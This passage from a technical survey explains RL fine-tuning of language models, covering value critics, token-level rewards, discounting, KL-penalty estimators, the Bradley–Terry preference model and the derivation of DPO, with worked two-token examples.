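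Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that using a larger critic did little to reduce its errors. They held the policy fixed and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the policy's success on mathematics problems, repeating the training ten times at each size. The errors varied sharply between repetitions.

They suspect that a single pass through the network does not allow enough computation to estimate values accurately. Their theoretical argument uses specially constructed decision problems whose values are provably hard to compute, and it does not establish whether the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are that hard. They propose a critic that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to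 complete the same half-finished solution correctly. This critic's errors fell more reliably with model size than an ordinary critic's did, and it produced better policies in long training runs. However, it rates whole segments rather than tokens and has to generate text for every rating.

Wei and colleagues found that the answer also depends on how many responses go into each update. They compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, using a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With 4 or 16 responses per update, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. With 1,024 or more, GRPO tied with the PPO variants that bootstrapped lightly and beat the one that bootstrapped heavily. One would expect this pattern from the table above, since larger batches average away noise but not bias. It also fits the results in "Back to Basics", where reward fell as λ moved towards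 0.

In a second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model carried out long tasks on a computer's command line. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the estimated compute (91 GPU-hours versus 342). With 2,048 attempts, the methods tied. Each setting had only one training run, and the critics were given the tests that would grade the task, which PPO's critics usually lack. Such information need not bias the baseline, provided that it adds nothing to what is already known about which token the policy will choose next.

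### Rewards for individual tokens

Another approach is to reward tokens before the end of the response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues argue in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) that this can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

The proof concerns one prompt, a vocabulary of N tokens and responses of length L. The reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under a strong language model, and the reward for a token is the logarithm of its probability under the same model, given the text so far. To find the response with the highest reward, a learner that receives only scores for whole responses has to try all Nᴸ of them. With a reward for every token, it needs at most N^(ξ+1) samples (or Nᴸ if that is smaller), where ξ is a number such that at least one response has probability N^(−ξ) or more.

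The learner can use token rewards to find the probability of every prefix, which saves samples by allowing pruning. A response can't be more probable than any of its prefixes, so once a prefix's probability falls below N^(−ξ), the learner can skip every response that starts with it. With a vocabulary of two tokens, responses three tokens long and ξ = 1, four samples are enough instead of eight.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. The learner is given exact token rewards, and it treats responses as related only through shared prefixes, whereas a neural network generalises. With 128,000 tokens and ξ = 1, the improved bound is still about 16 billion responses for one prompt. More importantly, the proof compares two kinds of feedback, not two framings of the same feedback. A token-level MDP with a reward only at the end gives the learner no more information than a bandit does,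 and the larger count applies to both.

Training data rarely include a reward for each token, so Zhong and colleagues derived token rewards from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses and can be interpreted as learning a value for each token. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), rewards a token according to how much more probable it is under a DPO-trained model than under the reference policy. It adds a reward model's score at the end of the response, then trains the policy with PPO.

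RTO, PPO and DPO all started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses, the length-corrected scores were 27.0% for RTO, 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, RTO scored 20.3% and PPO 16.2%. RTO also reached PPO's level with an eighth of the data. These gains are substantial, but RTO and PPO optimised different rewards. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined the DPO signal with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. To isolate the effect of when the reward is given, one would give PPO the same total reward as RTO, but all at the last token.

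If token rewards add up to the same score, the average gradient does not depend on when they arrive, which suggests that changing their timing alone has limited effect. Earlier rewards can still reduce noise in the gradient estimate, and they can help a bootstrapping critic because reward information passes back through fewer tokens.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) spreads a reward model's score over the tokens according to estimates of how much each one contributed. Compared with a single final reward, using one estimate, called SHAP, raised the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model from 48.7% to 54.0% on one dataset but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on another. A combination of two estimates beat the single final reward on both, at 56.3% and 64.8%, but it had also been tuned through a search over 25 settings.

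Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that finer rewards can make training less stable. People's preferences are noisy and apply to whole responses, so dividing them among tokens may reward or penalize individual tokens because of errors in the reward model. They propose dividing the score among sentences first. This objection is weaker when a program checks a mathematical answer, because the final score is usually reliable and the difficulty is working out which tokens contributed to it.

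### Discounting and length

With γ below 1, a correct answer is worth less the more tokens it takes. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 if it comes after 1,000 tokens and 0.82 if it comes after 200. Suppose a model can answer in 200 tokens and be right half the time, or reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The discounted values are about 0.41 and 0.33, so training favours the short answer even though it is wrong five times as often.

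The effect reverses for penalties. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, the penalty shrinks with distance, so the policy can improve its return by making wrong answers longer.

Discounting also changes how much credit each token in a response receives. The usual update multiplies each token's gradient by the discounted return from that token onward, so in a correct 1,000-token answer the last token gets a weight of 1 and the first gets 0.37. An early decision about how to approach the problem receives less credit than the closing words, even though it may matter more.

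Reducing λ also lowers the weight of the final reward for early tokens, but it shifts that weight to the critic's predictions, which introduce no preference for short answers if the critic is accurate. A γ below 1, by contrast, changes the training objective however good the critic is.

Developers usually set γ to 1 and control length through the reward, for example by penalizing responses over a limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that mild discounting could serve the same purpose but note that researchers have hardly tried it. An explicit penalty has the practical advantage that developers can apply it only beyond a chosen length, whereas discounting penalizes every token from the start.

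## The penalty for leaving the reference model

So far the objective has contained only the score. Most RLHF training also subtracts the KL penalty, measured from a reference policy that is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. With a penalty of strength β, the objective for a prompt x is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

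The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the trained policy and the reference model are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert gives the usual reason for penalising it, which is that a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that optimises it without restraint will exploit its errors. The penalty also helps keep the text fluent.

### The best policy under the penalty

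This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they can be combined:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

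and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the remaining divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, traces it to earlier work on control.

In the two-token example, let the initial policy be the reference and set β to 1.

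| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^R | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.17 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.42 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1.601 | 1 |

The expected reward rises from 0.35 to 0.59, with a divergence of 0.12 from the reference. A policy that always succeeded would have an expected reward of 1, but its penalty would be at least 1.05, so it would do worse than the reference. With β = 0.1, success becomes nearly certain, but BA is still 2.5 times as likely as AB, as in the reference, because both have the same reward.

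### The same optimum token by token

The token-level version works backwards from the end of the response. Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward, net of the penalty, that any policy can obtain from state s onwards. Choosing the next token is then a small version of the problem just solved, in which a token is worth its immediate reward plus the V* of the state it leads to. The solution is the soft Bellman equation:

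$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,a) + V^*(s_{t+1})}{\beta}\right)$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,a) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

V* is zero once the response has ended. The equation is "soft" because it replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman optimality equation with a smoothed maximum, which approaches the true maximum as β shrinks.

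In the example, V* is log(0.8 + 0.2e) = 0.295 after A and log(0.5 + 0.5e) = 0.620 after B. At the prompt it is log(1.601) = 0.471, using the 1.601 from the table. The optimal probability of starting with A is therefore 0.5 × exp(0.295 − 0.471) = 0.42, which is the sum of the table's values for AA and AB.

The two routes give any response the same probability. Multiplying the token probabilities adds their exponents, and every intermediate V* cancels because it appears once with each sign. This leaves the total reward minus V*(x), where V*(x) = β log Z(x). The cancellation requires deterministic transitions, since a random reply from the environment would leave a difference between the expected V* and the actual one.

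Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this argument to move DPO from the bandit framing to the token-level one. They also point out that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. Under the KL penalty, one such reward is β log(π/π_ref) for each token. So a model can be optimal in this sense and still behave badly.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, also learn action values for tokens by training directly on the soft Bellman equation. Their method matched PPO on the penalised objective in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and a language model judge preferred its responses more often than PPO's. They also prove that the method is equivalent to a version of PPO in a specific sense, so the similar scores are not surprising.

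### Penalised training as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the optimal policy as the posterior, while exp(R/β) acts as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that Bayesian inference describes the training better than reward maximisation does. Since J differs from −β KL(π‖π*) only by a constant, training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest one.

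Their main argument is that without a penalty, an optimal policy loses diversity because it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. If a user asks for a poem, the optimal policy writes the same poem every time. The KL penalty is an extra restraint if the goal is to maximise reward, but the Bayesian view makes it part of the definition of the target.

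The Bayesian reading also connects training with methods that leave the model unchanged. Suppose a dialogue system must never swear. The target is the reference distribution with every response that contains a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Developers can fine-tune a policy towards this target, or sample from the reference model and discard responses that contain swear words. Both methods approximate the same distribution, and a bad result could come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation.

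Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that RL may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, and that Generative Distributional Control gives results comparable to those of penalised RL while minimising a divergence that cannot be rewritten as expected reward. They also note that the penalised objective counts as expected reward only if the reward includes −β log(π/π_ref). This term changes whenever the policy does, whereas an MDP's reward function normally stays fixed while the policy learns.

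The reading describes the optimum, and real training may end far from it. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.05. The reward multiplies the correct answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the posterior gives a correct answer 99.8% of the time. But training starts from the reference model, so it will probably never sample a correct answer. Clay and colleagues observed this failure at much higher starting probabilities. With a pass-or-fail reward for producing a particular film quotation, a model that started at about 3.5% learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

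The penalty also protects diversity less than the argument suggests when β is small. At β = 0.001, a score difference of 0.01 between two responses that are equally probable under the reference model makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other in the posterior. If that difference is an error in the reward model, the exact posterior reproduces the error. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

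### Estimating the penalty and its gradient

Training software cannot sum over all possible responses, so it uses sampled responses to estimate the divergence. The common estimators are K1, K2 and K3. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as RLHF with PPO does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. This choice can change what the model learns.

The first token of the two-token example shows why. Suppose training has lowered the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.2. The true divergence is 0.193, and its derivative with respect to u, the parameter that controls this token, is −0.222, so raising u reduces the divergence and makes A more likely again. The table gives the average result for each estimator, with ρ = π/π_ref.

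| Estimator | Formula | Average value (true 0.193) | Gradient when added to the loss (true −0.222) | Gradient when placed in the reward (true −0.222) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log ρ | 0.193 | 0 | −0.222 |
| K2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.172 | −0.222 | +0.049 |
| K3 | log ρ + 1/ρ − 1 | 0.193 | −0.300 | +0.078 |

K3 is popular because it has the right average and little noise. Its variance here is an eighth of K1's. But an accurate estimate of a quantity need not have an accurate gradient. A change in the policy alters both the estimate k for a given response and how often that response occurs, so the gradient has two parts:

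$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta k\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Putting k in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, because the software differentiates k and treats the samples as fixed. If k is in the reward instead, the software treats it as a constant, which gives only the second part. The first part averages to zero for K1, so K1 gives the full gradient in the reward but only zero-mean noise in the loss.

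K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in this example. K3 is largest for tokens that the policy produces much less often than the reference does, so penalising it makes those tokens even rarer.

K3 in the loss does pull the policy back, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. They regard this as a bug in widely used code, whereas *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives losses for both directions as legitimate options. The two directions have different optimal policies. In the two-token example at β = 1, the optimal policy succeeds 59.2% of the time with the swapped divergence and 59.4% with the intended one. At β = 0.1 the figures are 93.7% and 99.99%, because the swapped divergence heavily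 penalizes giving very low probability to anything the reference model would write.

Tang and Munos found a similar pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, putting K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave about the same reward for a given divergence. They also trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a large divergence between the two. Putting K3 in the loss then made little progress, while using the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

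They also identify a mistake in many implementations, which multiply each token's gradient by only that token's log-ratio. A token can be ordinary under the reference policy and still lead to a passage where the two policies disagree. The correct update therefore uses the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, just as a return adds up later rewards. In the imitation experiment, including the later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

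In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with either K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, as expected from its wrong sign. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward did better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

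These gains may partly reflect the strength of the penalty. The comparison uses the same β for both methods, but that β can restrain each policy by a different amount. Both methods also scored higher with a lower β. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing policies at equal divergence, and found the two methods nearly tied on mathematics.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries correct K3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects K3 by multiplying it by the importance ratio between the current policy and the one that sampled the token. Differentiating the product supplies the missing part of the gradient for each token's own divergence, but not for the token's effect on later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes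 the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and samples only from the rest.

### Training without the penalty

Some RLVR recipes, including the 2025 GRPO variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, avoid these problems by dropping the penalty (setting β to zero). A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens the main reason for staying near the reference, and learning to reason at length may require moving far from it. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed to hold the reference model.

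Shah and colleagues' results partly support this. A lower β gave higher scores when samples came from the current policy. But in asynchronous training, where responses come from a policy several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable. A small penalty (β = 0.005) in either of the two stable forms prevented this. Regularly replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty, so the benefit may come more from limiting how fast the policy changes than from keeping it close to the original model.

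Even in RLHF, it is unclear how much the explicit penalty adds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at a given divergence from the starting model, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the quality the score is supposed to measure. Stopping training at a chosen divergence did about as well. Without a penalty, however, the optimum is again the collapsed policy that Korbak and colleagues describe, and how much diversity remains depends on when training stops.

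### Changing what counts as success

If a model with the desired behaviour already exists, training can use it as the target. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and is trained to minimise its divergence from this teacher. This is the penalised objective with β = 1 and a reward of log(π_teacher/π_ref), because the reference probabilities cancel and leave −KL(π‖π_teacher). In practice, each token's reward is log(π_teacher/π), which has no lower limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −11.5.

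In *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the teacher with a mixture of teacher and student. If the two were weighted equally, the same token would receive about −0.7. Their method also reuses samples and changes how later tokens count. They report that it scored 25.84 percentage points higher than standard distillation on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

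Other researchers want to keep several good outcomes likely without relying on a reference model. In the two-token example, AB and BA earn the same reward, but the initial policy samples BA 2.5 times as often, so training reinforces BA more often and widens the gap. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels this advantage. If the divisor is held fixed during differentiation, the average update is the sum of R∇log π over all outcomes. Maximum-likelihood training gives the same update on data where each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. At the optimum, AB and BA each have a probability of 0.5. Researchers can still add a KL penalty, but they no longer need it to prevent collapse.

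A different maximum-likelihood objective changes how much weight each prompt gets. If p is the probability of answering a prompt correctly, ordinary RLVR maximises the average of p. Maximising the average of log p, the log-likelihood of a correct answer, multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p. A prompt with a 5% success rate then gets a weight of 20, and one with a 90% success rate gets 1.1. Maximising pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds, multiplies the gradient by K(1 − p)^(K−1). For K = 4, the same two prompts get weights of 3.4 and 0.004, so training almost ignores prompts that the model usually gets right. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) instead starts from an update rule and recovers the function of p that the rule maximises.

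Set reinforcement learning generalises pass@K by scoring a group of responses together. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses to a prompt, forms subsets of a fixed size and gives each subset one score. That score is the subset's average reward multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, which a language model judges. A response's advantage is the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the overall mean score.

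Suppose two of three responses are correct and use the same strategy, while the third is wrong and uses a different one. Count diversity as 1 if a pair uses different strategies and 0 if not. The correct pair then scores 0, and each mixed pair scores ½. The wrong response has an advantage of +1/6 and each correct one has −1/12, so the update makes the wrong response more likely. Orney and colleagues intend this, because an unfamiliar strategy may need several attempts before it works. They report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics tests, and better results from majority voting. The objective suits uses where a checker or a vote selects among many attempts, but favouring unusual wrong responses could harm a user who reads only one answer.

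## Learning from comparisons between responses

The penalised objective takes the score R(x, y) as given. In RLHF, this score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between two responses. Turning these choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

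$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected, training minimises the average of −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)).

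Only differences between scores matter, so adding any amount f(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x doesn't change how those responses compare. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean the first response is better. Adding f(x) is harmless in training because a baseline computed from the same prompt removes it.

The scale of the scores is a problem because it reflects how reliably raters agree, not how much they care. If 99% of raters reject a response with a spelling mistake, the reward model's score gap is log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. If a response contains a false medical claim that is hard to spot and only 60% reject it, the gap is 0.4. A policy that maximises the score therefore gains about eleven times as much from fixing the spelling as from correcting the medical claim.

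Theorists call this kind of problem a contextual dueling bandit. The learner picks two actions for a context and finds out only which one won. It chooses each pair as it goes, whereas preference training for language models usually starts from a fixed collection of comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model also has a trajectory version, which gives every token a reward and compares the totals:

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r(s_t^w, y_t^w) - \sum_{t} r(s_t^l, y_t^l)\right)$$

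Comparisons between complete responses can show only how their total rewards differ, not how each total is divided among the tokens.

### A reward for the response, an optimiser for the tokens

Classical RLHF, as in InstructGPT, scores whole responses but optimises the policy token by token. With the KL penalty included, the reward that PPO receives for token t is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

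In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues call this an "interesting contradiction". The two halves are mathematically consistent, because the token rewards add up to the penalised score of the whole response. The difficulty is that the critic has to value fragments of text, although raters compared only complete responses.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO removes the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β) and divides by the normalising sum Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

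$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both. It cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

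DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π_θ, and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. The policy then generates text, and its scaled log-ratio to the reference, r̂ = β log(π_θ/π_ref), serves as the reward model.

We can check the cancellation in the two-token example with β = 1. The optimal policy raises the probability of AB from 0.10 to 0.17 and lowers that of AA from 0.40 to 0.25, so the log-ratios are +0.53 and −0.47. Each log-ratio equals the true reward minus log Z (0.47), so log Z cancels when we subtract them, and the difference is exactly 1. DPO's formula therefore predicts that people prefer AB to AA 73% of the time, just as the original rewards do.

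The gradient of the loss shows what one comparison does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight the worse the policy ranks the pair. The weight starts at 0.5, when the policy and reference are the same. It is 0.27 if the policy ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 1, and 0.73 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. In the 2023 experiments, a version without this weight could produce degenerate text. The full method, tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters, controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

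As in REINFORCE, one weight multiplies the gradient of every token in a response. If the two responses being compared start with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can reduce it while making both less probable. Many developers noticed that the preferred responses became less likely during DPO training and found this odd. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with an identity:

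$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the reference model's typical responses must lose log-probability on average. In the two-token example, the average change is −0.12. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those its typical responses. The lost probability goes to other text, possibly text that no rater has seen.

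### Logits as action values

DPO's derivation treats the response as a single action. *From r to Q* derives the same loss from the token-level MDP, and this derivation gives each token an implied reward.

The last layer of a language model computes a number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax then makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The optimal policy under the KL penalty has the same form. Define the soft action value of a token as its reward, plus β times its log-probability under the reference, plus the optimal value of the state that follows:

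$$Q^*(s_t,a) = r(s_t,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

V*(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the optimal policy is a softmax with logits Q*/β. The logits of any language model, multiplied by β, can therefore serve as the soft action values for some token reward.

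Rafailov and colleagues prove that in the token-level MDP, each reward function has exactly one Q*, and each Q* belongs to exactly one reward function. If two different reward functions had the same Q*, we could work backwards from the ends of responses to the first token where their rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so V* of the next state is the same for both. The two values of Q* at this token would then differ by exactly the difference in reward, which contradicts the assumption that they are the same. In the other direction, anyone who knows Q* can compute V* and solve the definition above for r. The argument relies on no state recurring, which holds because text only grows.

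A policy determines less than Q* does, because adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. So many token rewards share one optimal policy. They are related by potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999:

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here Φ can be any function of the text so far that is zero once the response has ended. Along a response the added terms sum to −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. Shaping therefore changes neither the best policy nor the predicted preferences. DPO's implied token reward is the case where Φ is V*:

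$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

With deterministic transitions, these rewards again sum to R − V*(x). V*(x) cancels between two responses just as β log Z(x) did, so the loss is the same as before. Within that limit, DPO can represent any token reward up to shaping. The table compares the original rewards in the two-token example with those that an exactly optimal DPO policy implies.

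| Response | Original token rewards | Implied token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0, 0 | −0.18, −0.30 |
| AB | 0, 1 | −0.18, +0.70 |
| BA | 0, 1 | +0.15, +0.38 |
| BB | 0, 0 | +0.15, −0.62 |

The implied rewards for AB's tokens resemble the earlier advantages of −0.15 and +0.80, but they measure each token against the best policy under the penalty rather than the initial policy. In both cases the opening A counts against AB, even though only whole responses received scores.

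### Do the implied rewards find the right tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a real model. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implied rewards were low for the wrong words and changed little elsewhere, and the second error stood out even after the first. Two other posts gave similar results, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the wrong words.

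The result is suggestive, since DPO's training data contained no labels for individual words. But these are three hand-picked examples with blatant factual errors, and the paper doesn't measure how often the method finds the right word. The researchers call for a larger study.

Their second experiment used the implied rewards for search. In theory, the continuation with the highest reward plus future value is also the most probable one under the optimal policy. Beam search looks for it approximately, by keeping the few most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the ones people had preferred. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, responses became much longer and the win rate fell, which the paper interprets as over-optimisation of a flawed reward. The improvement fits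 the theory, but beam search can also help models with no preference training. A comparison with the SFT model would show how much of the gain came from DPO.

Even a perfectly trained DPO policy may not reveal which parts of a response a person valued. One rater might like AB for its ending, giving its tokens rewards of 0 and 1. Another might give 1 point to any response that opens with A but take the point away if a second A follows, so AB earns 1 and then 0, while AA earns 1 and then −1. If the two raters agree on the scores for BA and BB, they make the same choices between complete responses, so DPO assigns the tokens of AB credits of −0.18 and +0.70 in both cases. Telling the raters apart would require asking them about parts of responses.

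*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the interpretation of logits as action values to supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons between responses. That is a reason to be cautious about the interpretation, because a reward that fits the logits need not resemble human judgement.

### When people judge decisions

The trajectory version of Bradley–Terry assumes that people add up rewards. In the regret model, which Rafailov and colleagues credit to Knox and colleagues, people instead judge how good the decisions were. The probability of a preference depends on the advantages of the actions under the optimal policy:

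$$P(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\left(\sum_t A^*(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \sum_t A^*(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right)$$

Suppose a person compares two half-finished proofs. Neither has earned any reward yet, so the summed-reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, while the regret model predicts that the person will favour the one on the right track. In the two-token example, the fragments A and B both have a reward of 0, but their advantages under the optimal penalised policy are −0.18 and +0.15, so the regret model predicts that 58% of people choose B.

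For complete responses to the same prompt, the advantages sum to R − V*(x), so the two models make identical predictions. We therefore can't determine which is right from the standard preference data for language models. Their predictions differ for fragments of responses and when luck affects the outcome. If one software agent finds a bug by careful testing and another by a wild guess, the outcomes are equal, but a person who judges decisions would prefer the careful agent.

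Contrastive Preference Learning, a 2024 method by Hejna and colleagues, builds on the regret model. A policy's log-probabilities express its advantages, so the method can train the policy directly from preferences, as DPO does. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it also applies to general MDPs, not just the token-level one.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

Both models still assume that people's choices reflect an underlying reward. Suppose instead that a person compares two responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three.

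| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Best | Worst | Middle |
| G | Middle | Best | Worst |
| H | Worst | Middle | Best |

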